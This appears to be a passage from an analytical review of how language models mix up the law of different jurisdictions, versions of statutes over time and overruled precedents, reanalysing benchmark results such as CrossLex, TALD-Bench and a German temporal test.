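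Joint questions also require the model to know which rule belongs where, since the right option assigns a conclusion to each place by name. GPT-5.6 answered 98.1% of them correctly. They are easier than matching questions because a model can rule out an option by spotting one false part, but a model that could not tell Chinese from German law should have done poorly on them too.

The separate scores for China, California and Germany show more clearly what went wrong. Yang and colleagues publish percentages rather than counts, so the first step is to check that the percentages share a denominator. If they do, each must equal a whole number of questions divided by the same total. A total of 536 fits all four matching scores for fourteen of the seventeen models, including every model in the table. The calculation leaves out the three smallest Qwen3.5 models because they don't fit. The scores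 on the other tasks fit totals of 231 and 462. The three totals add up to 1,229, which is a fifth of 6,149, the share that the team set aside for testing.

Each of the 536 questions required three assignments, one each for China, California and Germany, for a total of 1,608. GPT-5.6 got 255 right for China, 250 for California and 272 for Germany, which leaves 831 wrong. It got all three right on 234 questions and at least one wrong on the other 302, with an average of 2.75 wrong assignments per failed question. Claude got 492, 511 and 512 right, which leaves 93 wrong across 70 failed questions, an average of 1.33.

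GPT-5.6 tended to get either all three assignments right or all three wrong. Its 302 failures contained 831 wrong assignments, so all three must have been wrong in at least 227 of those failures. These were not simple swaps of two places' rules, which would have left one assignment right.

The citation scores show the same pattern. Failed questions add nothing to Grounded Joint, so the gap between a model's plain citation score and its Grounded Joint score comes entirely from the questions it failed. For GPT-5.6, the gap is 18.7 − 16.0 = 2.7 points. It failed 56.3% of questions, so its average citation score on those questions was about 5%. For Claude, the gap is 6.3 points and it failed 13.1% of questions, which gives an average of about 48%. The next table gives the results of both calculations for all seven models.

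| Model | Wrong assignments per failed question | Citation score, correct questions | Citation score, failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.81 | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.75 | 37% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.40 | 47% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.57 | 29% | 25% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.38 | 51% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.33 | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.28 | 48% | 48% |

A model that recalled three rules but mixed up which legal system each belonged to would still tend to cite the right provisions. Claude, Qwen and GLM cite about as well when they fail as when they succeed, but GPT-5.6 and Gemini cite almost nothing valid when they fail, most likely because many of their answers were blank, cut short or in a form the scoring program could not read. The program would count each such answer as three wrong assignments and no citations. DeepSeek's figures suggest a mixture of these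 answers and real mistakes.

This remains an inference until someone counts the unreadable answers. Yang and colleagues plan to release their materials once a conference or journal accepts the paper. The count could change the ranking. Between 227 and 264 of GPT-5.6's failures had all three assignments wrong. If all of those were format failures, GPT-5.6 matched between 76% and 86% of the remaining questions correctly, and the upper end of that range is close to Claude's score.

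Confusion about the law produces a different pattern of results. GLM-4-9B, a small model, answered 78.8% of single-system questions correctly but only 5.2% of questions that required matching conclusions to places. For any given place, it chose the right conclusion about a third of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among three options. Its citations were no worse on the questions it failed than on those it got right.

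Claude's failures are probably real too, but at least 47 of the 70 had only one wrong assignment. A swap between two places would make two assignments wrong, so most of the failures were not swaps. In these cases, the model must have either given one place a false conclusion from the pool or used another place's conclusion twice. In the membership case, for example, a model could attach the German wording to China as well because the two rules are so alike, and few lawyers would call that a serious mistake.

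Ignorance doesn't explain the stronger models' errors. Qwen3.7-Max answered every single-system question on Chinese law correctly and missed 6.5% of those on German law. On matching questions, it was wrong about China 20.5% of the time and about Germany 5.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues' conclusion holds for these models, although the gap between knowing and matching is much smaller than it appears from GPT-5.6's score.

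### Terms that look equivalent and are not

Yang and colleagues paired their issues by the problem the law has to solve, because rules that do the same job often have different names. Two legal systems also sometimes use what looks like the same term for different things, which is more misleading.

Many contracts include a clause that fixes in advance the sum a party will owe for breaking them. English lawyers call it a liquidated damages clause if the courts will enforce it, and a penalty clause if they won't. The French term *clause pénale* looks like "penalty clause", but *Penalty Clauses In England And France* (2004) notes that it covers both English notions. Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial law principles, pairs the German *Vertragsstrafe* with "penalty clause" and *Schadenspauschalierung* with "liquidated damages clause", but a *Vertragsstrafe* is normally valid. According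 to a United Nations paper, civil-law systems, whose private law rests on codes, also use "penalty clause" for a clause that is valid on its face.

Marín García's *Enforcement of Penalty Clauses in Civil and Common Law* traces the difference to ideas about what a contract is for. In common-law countries, paying compensation for a broken promise counts as a proper way to honour it, so a clause that punishes the breach goes too far. Civil-law countries treat liability for breach as a sanction, and the parties may set a sum above the likely loss to press each other to perform.

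Suppose a supplier promises to pay €100,000 if a machine arrives late. The machine arrives late, and the buyer loses €10,000. An English or American court that finds the sum to be a penalty sets the clause aside, so the buyer has to prove the loss and recovers €10,000. A French judge may reduce the sum if it is manifestly excessive, but the clause remains in force. In Spain, according to Marín García, courts do not reduce a sum merely because it is too high, so the buyer would get €100,000 for exactly the breach that the contract described. German courts can reduce an excessive penalty unless a merchant promised it in the course of business, in which case the supplier also owes the full amount.

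If a chatbot translates *clause pénale* as "penalty clause" and adds that courts do not enforce penalty clauses, it wrongly tells a French supplier that a binding clause is void. A bilingual dictionary would not reveal this mistake. The opposite error, telling an English buyer that a judge will reduce the sum to a reasonable figure, could lead the buyer to keep no proof of the loss.

Replacing "French law" with "civil law" doesn't reduce the risk of error, as the German and Spanish outcomes show. French judges can also raise an absurdly low agreed sum, a power that Marín García found in no other European system he compared. According to Baum's *Penalty Clauses* (2012), the agreed sum normally replaces damages in France, even if the creditor can prove that he lost more, whereas in Germany he can claim the rest of his loss.

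Even specialists disagree about details. Baum groups Austria with Germany as a country whose courts cannot reduce penalties in commercial contracts. Marín García, also writing in 2012, finds no separate Austrian rule for commerce. A model trained on both texts has learned opposite statements from two respectable sources.

"Common law" is also too broad a label. Baum gives the older English test, which depended on whether the sum was a genuine attempt to estimate the loss beforehand. The UK Supreme Court replaced that test in 2015. *The Institutional Window* (2026) states the newer one, under which courts strike down sums "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest", but attributes it to common-law jurisdictions in general. According to Marín García, American courts instead ask whether the amount was reasonable, given the parties' expected loss or the actual loss, and how hard the loss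 was to prove. In a leading 1914 case, a Connecticut court upheld $15 a day for late delivery of a yacht priced at $5,500.

Researchers have made the same mistake when writing tests. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, illustrates legal reasoning with a contract that sets damages of one million for a Toyota Corolla. Without naming a legal system, the example presents as "the law" the rule that courts enforce such clauses unless the sum is exorbitant or unconscionable, and concludes that this clause should not be enforced. A French judge would reduce the sum and enforce the lower amount, so a model that gave the French answer would have failed the test.

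CrossLex covers contract law, but Yang and colleagues publish scores by branch of law rather than by issue. Their results therefore can't show whether models make more mistakes with false equivalents than with rules that have plainly different names.

### Evidence from Taiwan and Saudi Arabia

Taiwan has a civil-law system with strong German and Japanese influences, but it has borrowed some statutes from the United States. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) translated Taiwanese exam questions from 2024 into English and tested GPT-4o on them. Its overall accuracy barely changed, but it did better in English on a statute that draws on American ethics laws and requires public servants to declare their property. It did worse on subjects that depend on local numerical thresholds, such as tax, border control and disability rights.

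English wording may lead a model towards American law, which would help where Taiwan copied that law and hurt where Taiwan set its own figures. But Chen and colleagues did not check whether the wrong answers contained American figures, and poor translation could have the same effect. They attribute the improvement to the close match between the English and Chinese terms in the borrowed statute. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

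A cleaner experiment would keep the language constant and change only the law. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which compares six legal systems, proposes doing this with Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Penalty clauses would suit this comparison because the German exception for merchants has no Swiss counterpart. Switzerland would also allow the opposite test, changing the language but not the law, since its Federal Supreme Court publishes in German, French and Italian.

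*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, the study of Saudi data protection law, provides some evidence against swapping. It includes questions about rights that exist in the European Union's data protection regulation but not in the Saudi law, such as the right to move one's data to another provider. The European article numbers are well known (20 for that right, 21 for objecting to the use of one's data and 22 for automated decisions), so they should have turned up in answers about Saudi Arabia if models confused the two laws. None of the 15 answers contained them.

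The models' mistakes were within the Saudi law. When they cited the wrong article for a question that had an answer, that article was within three of the right one 40% of the time. They also overused a few articles, wrongly citing Article 13, which covers what an organisation must tell people, 12 times. Some answers confused the statute with the regulations under it. When asked which article of the statute set a deadline that appears only in the regulations, the models named an article in six of nine answers.

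However, a model that invents a Saudi article for a European right, rather than citing the European article, has still accepted that the right exists in Saudi Arabia. The question suggested that it does, so the test can't show whether the model imported European law or just agreed with the question. The test covers only three free models and a handful of questions, but it shows that a model can be badly wrong about one country's law without copying the best-known similar law.

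### Swaps between American states

Curran and colleagues found that error rates differ by city, but an error rate does not show which legal system's rule a model gave instead. Individual wrong answers often don't show this either. Fortune (2024) reported that in early 2024, four of five chatbots wrongly said that people in Nevada could not register to vote in the last weeks before an election. Nevada has allowed registration on election day since 2019. The chatbots may have given another state's rule, or Nevada's own rule from before the change.

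Local Government Lawyer reports that the think tank Demos tested chatbots before the 2026 Scottish election and found wrong information about whether voters had to bring identification. Voters need photo ID at a UK general election but not at a Scottish parliamentary one. ChatGPT gave testers the correct general election rule in the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*. If a chatbot told Scottish voters to bring ID, it may have applied that rule to the wrong election.

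Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, found a way to trace wrong answers to their source. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, has income limits that differ by state. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in all fifty states and the District of Columbia, as of July 2025 and as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Each model answered all 153 questions twice, with no search tools and little or no reasoning beforehand. Feng counted a wrong number as a swap only if the same model gave it both times.

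A wrong number that equals another state's limit is weak evidence that the model confused the two states. The states share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so many wrong numbers will match some state's limit by chance. The number may also be a past limit from the same state. Claude gave 41% as the limit for parents in Oklahoma. That is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Some limits also have two versions, because officials don't always add an allowance of five percentage points.

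Feng therefore first checked each wrong answer against figures from the state in question: the current limit, the same limit with the allowance treated the other way, and every limit in the official data books from 2018 to 2024. Feng then checked it against the common federal thresholds. Only answers that matched none of these could count as another state's rule. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's limit for 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. For infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT answered 405%, which is New York's limit. For parents, Claude was right only 21% of the time and GPT 28%, and old figures from the right state were a more common error than figures from the wrong state.

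Counting every wrong answer that matched another state's limit would have given Feng totals of 47 for GPT and 37 for Claude. A stricter check, which also excluded answers matching any other number in the asked state's entries, left 15 and 8. Some of those could still be chance matches or limits from before 2018. Feng also tested whether limits that a model knew for the correct state were especially likely to appear as its answers for other states, and found no significant sign of this, though only 35 limits were distinctive enough to trace.

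The number of apparent state swaps depended on how far back the records went. With only three earlier editions of the data book, GPT appeared to have swapped states 32 times and Claude 16. Adding the missing years reclassified seven of GPT's answers and six of Claude's as the right state's limit from the wrong year.

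## Which version of a law governs the facts

Many of the wrong Medicaid limits that Feng collected were from the right state but an earlier year. To avoid that error, a model has to know which versions a provision has had and choose the one that governs the facts. It can err by choosing a version that is too old or too new.

A recent change in German tenancy law makes both errors possible. A tenant whose landlord ends the lease can object on grounds of hardship. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the Civil Code required her to object in writing, which meant a letter signed by hand. Since 1 January 2025 she has needed only "text form", which includes email.

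Suppose she emails her objection in February 2025. A model whose training data ended in 2024 may give the stale answer that the email is invalid. Now suppose she sent the email in November 2024 and asks about it today. Because of newer-law bias, a model trained on the new text may answer that the email was valid, although the law at the time required a signature. More recent training data would correct the stale answer, but it would not remove the bias and might make it worse.

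### The date that counts

Under the principle of non-retroactivity, the version of a law that governs is normally the one in force when the legally decisive event took place. The date on which someone asks a chatbot about the dispute rarely matters. A dispute can involve several events, such as the signing of an agreement, its breach, the lawsuit and the ruling, and which one is decisive depends on the issue. For the form of the German tenant's objection, the decisive event is her objection, not her landlord's notice.

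China's Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes on 1 January 2021. As Huang and colleagues summarise the rules, the old statutes still govern earlier events, but the Code applies to those events if it better protects the parties' lawful rights or if the old law had no rule on the point. A court deciding a case under the old law may also use one of the Code's more specific provisions in its reasoning. Both laws can apply to the same contract. If it was signed in 2019, the Code governs a dispute over performance in 2022, but the old Contract Law normally governs a dispute over events that ended in 2020.

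Legal theorists therefore distinguish between a rule that is in force and a rule that applies. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) shows how a computer program can go wrong if it tracks only which rules are in force. Since 1 January 2015, South Korea has used revenue ceilings to decide whether a firm counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. A transitional clause let firms that had qualified under the old test keep that status until 31 March 2018. A firm above the new ceiling could therefore still qualify in March 2017, although the main text in force at the time suggested otherwise.

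Bae wrote the rules as a program and compared its results with 10,901 yearly statements by listed companies about their own status. Adding the transitional clause raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. The clause did not make clear whether firms could claim a further three-year grace period after March 2018. The companies' statements matched Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings gave different results. The clause still appears at the end of the current decree, although its effect ended in 2018.

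A rule can also be in force before it applies. The IRS publishes many of the figures for a tax year in the preceding autumn, so the newest document available when someone asks a question may apply only to the following year.

### How often the version changes the answer

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 51% cited at least one provision that has since changed or disappeared. Anyone who asks a chatbot about an old dispute therefore risks getting an answer based on the wrong version of the law.

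Using the wrong version of a provision does not always make a model's answer worse. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the facts of decided cases and the provisions the court had cited, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand today. For cases that relied on amended provisions, using today's text lowered the average mark by 0.25 points out of 10. The loss was 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule, and there was no loss where it had changed only the wording. For repealed provisions, which had no current text to supply, the loss was 0.79 points.

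Even when the average difference is small, the outcome of a single case can be completely reversed. In one of the cases, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. A court rejected the claim in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that applied the current text awarded her the money.

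Akarajaradwong and colleagues match each provision to the date of the decision rather than the date of the events. If the law changed while a case was pending, their "text in force" may be the wrong version. Their data contain signs of this problem, since some courts relied on provisions that the legislature had repealed before the ruling.

### Changes after the training cutoff

Prior and colleagues designed their German benchmark to test for both errors. They took provisions whose substance had changed from a private website that keeps dated versions of federal statutes. A language model then wrote short cases in which the old and new versions should lead to different results. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 drafts and accepted 312:

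- 115 questions depend on a change that took effect after 1 November 2024, which the team set as the training cutoff.
- 113 questions need an older version of a single provision.
- 84 questions need several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

The example of the tenant's email is one of the 115. In the benchmark's version, the landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025, and the tenant emails his objection on 20 February. The landlord replies that the objection must be a signed letter. The correct answer is that the email was enough.

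The models answered under four conditions. In the first, they relied on memory alone. In the second, they could search the web. In the other two, a program took the date from the question and excluded every version of a provision that was not valid on that date. The model named the statute it needed and received sections of it, in one condition through a search for similar text and in the other by choosing them from the table of contents.

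Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. The table shows the percentage that got full marks for the legal outcome.

| Model | Questions | No lookup | Web search | Date filter, text search | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Change after cutoff | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Change after cutoff | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 | Older version, one provision | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
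| GPT-5.2 | Older version, several provisions | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version, one provision | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version, several provisions | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older version, one provision | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older version, several provisions | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

For legal changes made after the models' training cutoff, the date filter raised the share of correct outcomes from 24–40% to 83–87%, and web search scored in between. Both models were old because they had to predate the changes. A newer model may know the email rule, but it will be out of date on changes made after its own training.

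The 40% figure overstates how well GPT-5.1 did. The model reached the right outcome on 46 of the 115 questions but got full marks for the version of the law on only 16, so at least 30 of its right outcomes came with a version that was wrong or partly wrong. None of its answers got full marks for reasoning. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, which random guessing would get right half the time.

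Claude Sonnet 3.7 did even worse, partly because of the instructions. The prompt required the models to rely only on the supplied legal texts and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. Without lookup, the models had no texts, so one that followed the prompt strictly would have refused every question. Claude refused 22 times, while GPT-5.1 never did. Excluding the refusals would raise Claude's share from 24% to 30%, which is still poor. The no-lookup figures therefore reflect both how each model handled the instruction and how outdated its knowledge was.

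Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, also object that an AI judge may share the bias it is supposed to detect and accept an answer because it matches the law the judge learned in training. Prior and colleagues had a legal expert mark 192 of the answers independently. Agreement with the AI judge, corrected for chance, was 0.75 overall, but only 0.59 to 0.64 for answers without lookup and with web search. This makes the scores in those two conditions less certain, though marking errors could hardly explain the gap of more than 40 points between answers without lookup and answers with the date filter.

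### Questions about older facts

In one of the questions that need an older version of a law, an auditor negligently approves a company's false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies today's law will award the company the full loss.

The date filter helped Claude Opus 4.5 most and DeepSeek v3.2 least on such questions. GPT-5.2 scored lower than Claude with the filter, partly because it refused to answer more often. On questions with several provisions, GPT-5.2 refused to answer 20 of 84 when it used the text search, and it answered 48 of the other 64 (75%) correctly.

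Web search was less reliable. It raised Claude's score on questions about one provision from 35% to 64% but did not improve GPT-5.2's. When Prior and colleagues split the questions by whether the facts fell before or after October 2014, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on the more recent facts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other conditions showed no significant difference between the two periods.

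Prior and colleagues suggest that web search favours recent pages and so returns too much current law. Models may add to the problem when they rank the results. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers changed only the dates on passages and asked seven older models to rank them. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average publication year of the top ten results rose by up to 4.8 years.

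The date filter avoids this by removing the wrong versions before the model sees them. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter for a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially. Cymbler and colleagues report an even larger benefit for French tax law, where the standard corporate rate fell in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022. On 209 questions about less familiar figures, eleven models averaged 3.0% accuracy from memory, 2.7% with the current text and 98.3% with a search that selected the version by date. The low scores partly reflect how the questions were chosen, because Cymbler and colleagues kept only those that every model had failed from memory, and the current text lacked the answers to nearly all of them. The 98.3% shows that models can find the correct figure when given the right version.

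But the filter works only if the program uses the right date. If the German landlord had given notice in December 2024 and the tenant had objected by email in January 2025, the two dates would fall under different versions of the law. The program would have to use the date of the objection, because that date determines which form the objection must take. It would also need to recognise transitional clauses such as the Korean one. Huang and colleagues likewise point out that filtering by date cannot settle which date is legally decisive.

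The filter also needs a complete set of dated texts, and Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions. Models cannot yet build one reliably. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), an earlier study asked models to work amendments into a statute's text, and they produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

### Chinese judgments before and after the Civil Code

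The German questions state a date and usually depend on one change in the law. Huang and colleagues set models a harder task with TALD-Bench, a collection of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts applied the Civil Code in half of them and the older statutes in the other half. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to list the governing provisions.

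The score for a case is the number of provisions for which the model chose the same version as the court, divided by the number of provisions that either of them selected:

score = matching provisions / provisions selected by the model or the court.

Suppose the court applied the old versions of provisions A and B. If the model lists the old version of A, the Code's version of B and an unnecessary provision C, one of its three answers matches, so it scores 0.33. If it lists the Code's versions of both A and B, it scores zero.

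The table shows the average scores of the nine models in the main comparison. In the last column, the instructions included a short reminder to consider the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
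| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Without the reminder, all nine models did far worse on old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors were citations of the Code where an older statute governed, and at most 14% were the reverse. Huang and colleagues also counted answers that cited both versions as errors, so the 69% to 94% may include some of those answers.

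The gap is smaller in newer models. On old-law cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 0.41 and Claude Opus 5.5 up to 0.32. Part of this improvement came with lower scores on new-law cases. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, the score at the highest effort setting rose from 0.01 to 0.32 on old-law cases but fell from 0.82 to 0.72 on new-law cases. The newer model applies the old statutes more often, including in some cases governed by the new law.

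### Knowledge, effort and reminders

When asked directly, the same models matched 88% to 100% of provisions to the right statute, so not knowing the older statutes explains little of this. One of the 50 provisions in that test lets grandchildren inherit the share of a parent who died before the grandparent. It can be recognized as the old Succession Law's version because the Code's version also gives this right to the children of a dead brother or sister.

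Another 16 questions tested whether the models could identify which law applies under a stated condition, such as a contract signed before the Code took effect and performed afterwards. All the models got more than 80% right. Each question is worth about six percentage points, so the test is too small to rank the models, but it does show that they have learned more about the transition than their answers on real cases suggest.

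More reasoning did not reliably improve scores on old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.01 and 0.03 at every effort setting. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.24 at high effort, but Qwen3-30B scored 0.29 in its non-reasoning version and only 0.02 in its reasoning version. That 0.29 was the highest old-law score among the nine models at any setting, though Qwen3-30B is one of the smallest. Without a reminder, old-law scores barely correlated (0.15 to 0.19) with scores on three general tests of science, academic problems and programming.

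The reminder in the table raised the old-law score of all nine models, although it stated no legal rule and did not say which version to choose. A longer reminder added a summary of non-retroactivity and its exceptions, and with it Qwen3-80B scored 0.51. Reminders mainly helped models that reason before they answer. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 0.29 to 0.26 with the short reminder and to 0.16 with the long one. With the long reminder, the correlations with the three general tests rose to between 0.46 and 0.76.

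Huang and colleagues tested the reminders only on old-law cases, so a higher score could mean either that the model checks the dates more carefully or that the word "retroactivity" makes it cite old law more often. The longer reminder could encourage the latter because it includes an instruction to pay particular attention to whether the facts require the old law. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the reminders on new-law cases too.

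Huang and colleagues also measured how uncertain four models were while they reasoned about versions. At each point where a model mentioned a statute or a word such as "retroactive", they calculated the entropy of its next word:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) × ln *p*(*w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the probability that the model gives to word *w*, and the sum covers every word that it could write next. The entropy is zero if the model is certain, and 0.69 if it is evenly split between two words.

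Reminders raised both entropy and accuracy in all four models. With the longer reminder, Qwen3-30B's entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.46 and its score from 0.02 to 0.45. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models stop treating the Code as the obvious choice and reconsider. The results fit that explanation, but entropy and accuracy do not always rise together. For Qwen3-235B, the longer reminder produced higher entropy than the short one but the same score. Entropy also doesn't show what the alternatives were, so it may reflect uncertainty about which statute governs or only about how to phrase the sentence.

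### How firmly the bias is established

Huang and colleagues call the bias towards newer law strong and systematic, while Prior and colleagues call their own evidence "mixed". The two teams made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than these descriptions suggest.

Prior and colleagues compared questions about facts from before October 2014 with questions about later facts. All of these questions need a version of the law that is no longer in force, so a model that always applied today's law would do badly on both groups, and the comparison would show no difference between them. The comparison can show whether models do worse as the facts get older, but not whether they tend to apply the current version instead of an earlier one. To test that, the benchmark would also need similar questions that today's law governs.

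TALD-Bench includes both old-law and new-law cases and, when a model chooses the wrong version of a law, records which one it chose. GPT-5.4 had the smallest gap of the nine models, scoring 0.46 lower on old-law cases than on new-law ones. The standard error of each average, which measures how far sampling could have shifted it, was below 0.01, so the differences are far too large to be due to sampling.

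The benchmark has other weaknesses. Its answer key is whatever the court cited, so a judge's mistake counts as the right answer. Two legally trained members of the team checked about 1% of the judgments, but only to see whether the program had extracted the text properly, not whether the court had chosen the right law. Each model was tested on at most 400 of the 25,978 cases on each side. Because the team balanced the two sides, the scores don't show how often the bias would mislead real users. If most people ask about recent events, a preference for the Code will usually be harmless.

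All of the cases also concern one unusually famous reform in one country. Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) tested models on South Korean law in *CALRK-Bench*. They described a judgment and a later change in the law, and asked when the act and the trial must have taken place for the court to reach that result. Each of the 100 questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 60% right when the new law had produced the result and 5% when the old law had. Llama 3.3 70B got 62% and 0%. The old-law scores are so far below chance that they suggest the models favoured the new law, rather than simply not knowing the answer.

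In this test, a little more reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on old-law questions from 20% to 72%, close to its 82% on new-law ones. The extra reasoning may have helped more here than in the Chinese cases because the Korean questions describe the change in the law, while the Chinese cases leave the model to notice it. However, only 8 of the 100 questions involve an amended statute. The others concern decisions in which a court struck down a law or changed its own case law.

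The tendency to apply newer law is therefore well established for the Chinese Civil Code, and the Korean results make it unlikely that the tendency is specific to China. There is much less evidence of it for ordinary amendments that change a single deadline or cap.

### Naming the version in force

Small amendments may cause a different problem, because models often can't identify which version of a law was in force. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine kinds of task about time in Chinese law. In one, models were given a statute's name and a date and had to name the version in force, such as the original Arbitration Law for a day in 1998. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 61%. On average, in 85% of the wrong answers, the model named the right statute but the wrong version.

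The stronger models were about 98% accurate at putting four events from a case in order or counting the days between two of them, so poor arithmetic is not the cause. They also did well when a question named a version of the law and asked only whether it was in force on a certain day. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3 Flash got 93% of these right and GPT-5.4 got 91%.

These results qualify the near-perfect scores on Huang and colleagues' knowledge test, which offered only two options and used provisions that a major reform had substantially changed. Models can evidently distinguish the old Succession Law from the Civil Code, but may lack the information to tell whether a statute's second or third amendment was in force in a given year. Missing knowledge may therefore explain a larger share of the errors on routine amendments than of those on the Code.

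The 61% may understate the models' knowledge. Under the instructions, a statute's name without a label meant the original version. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, 60% of its label errors were missing labels. It may have selected the original version as the one in force, or just omitted the label.

Published legal advice also often omits which version of a law it uses, which makes it hard for a model to learn which version applies. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) traces the citations in published legal answers and finds 116 that, by their dates, should refer to Vietnam's 2019 Labour Code but quote the repealed 2012 code. One answer, about a teacher's summer break, quotes Article 111 of the old code, on annual leave, but Article 111 of the new code is about weekly rest. A model trained on that answer would learn a real rule under an article number that now belongs to a different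 rule.

### Overruled precedents

Case law also has superseded versions. But when a court overrules a precedent, it normally applies its new reading to the case before it, even though the events took place before the ruling. A lawyer therefore can't just look up which precedent stood on the day of the events, as she often can with a statute.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognise an overruling. For each of 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, they gave five models the full text of the later opinion and asked which earlier case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro found them all in 73% of pairs and GPT-5 in 71%. Some wrong answers named only one of several overruled cases, others named a case that the opinion merely mentioned, and a few named a case that did not appear in it.

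The models did better on recent opinions. GPT-5 was correct on 82% of those from 1954 onwards, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those before 1882, though the last figure is based on only 17 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to unfamiliar language and citation styles. The decline shows that models read old opinions less well, but it doesn't show that they prefer new law to old.

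Zhang and colleagues then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 got 75% right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42%, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. When asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly said no every time, but this means little because a model can get the answer by comparing the two years. The experiment also had no pairs in which the later case cited the earlier one without overruling it, so it can't show how often models wrongly say that a valid precedent has been overruled.

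Free Law Project (2025), an American non-profit, tested models on 149 overruled Supreme Court opinions, looking for one that could help build a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat earlier ones. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) contains 6,294 claims about Supreme Court law in everyday language, each labelled as supported, refuted or overruled. The third label matters for claims that rest on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which were correct for thirty years until the Court overruled it. A fact-checker limited to "true" or "false" would have to ignore either the old ruling or the new one.

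## Rules of procedure and rules of substance

A rule from the right place and date can still be the wrong one if it belongs to another stage or kind of court case. When a Seattle landlord keeps a deposit for too long, Washington's 30-day rule makes him liable to his tenant. If she takes him to court, other rules determine how she must notify him, what evidence the judge may hear and when she can appeal.

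The 30-day rule is substantive and the others are procedural. The U.S. Supreme Court has defined procedure as "the judicial process for enforcing rights and duties recognized by substantive law".

A court normally follows its own procedure, but its choice-of-law rules may require it to decide the dispute itself under another place's law. A judge in Kansas may therefore use Texas law to decide whether a company broke a contract, and Kansas law to decide which documents the company must hand over. The law requires this combination, unlike the one that gave the Seattle tenant a deadline that neither state has. A model that applied only Texas law or only Kansas law to the whole case would get some questions wrong.

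### State claims in federal courts

A federal court in the United States can hear a claim under state law if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The court then applies state substantive law and federal procedural law (The Oklahoma Bar Journal, 2026). Before 1938, federal judges often disregarded state court decisions in such cases and worked out general principles for themselves. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*.

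*Erie* left open which rules count as substantive. In *Guaranty Trust Co. v. York* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a limitation period, the time within which a claimant has to sue. York had sued a bank in federal court for failing to protect investors in a corporation's debt, and an appeals court ruled that New York's limitation period did not bind the federal court. The Supreme Court disagreed, asking whether ignoring the state rule would significantly affect the result. Ignoring a rule that bars the claim plainly would. The Court reasoned that a claim brought too late for a state court should not succeed in a federal court a block away just because one party lives in another state.

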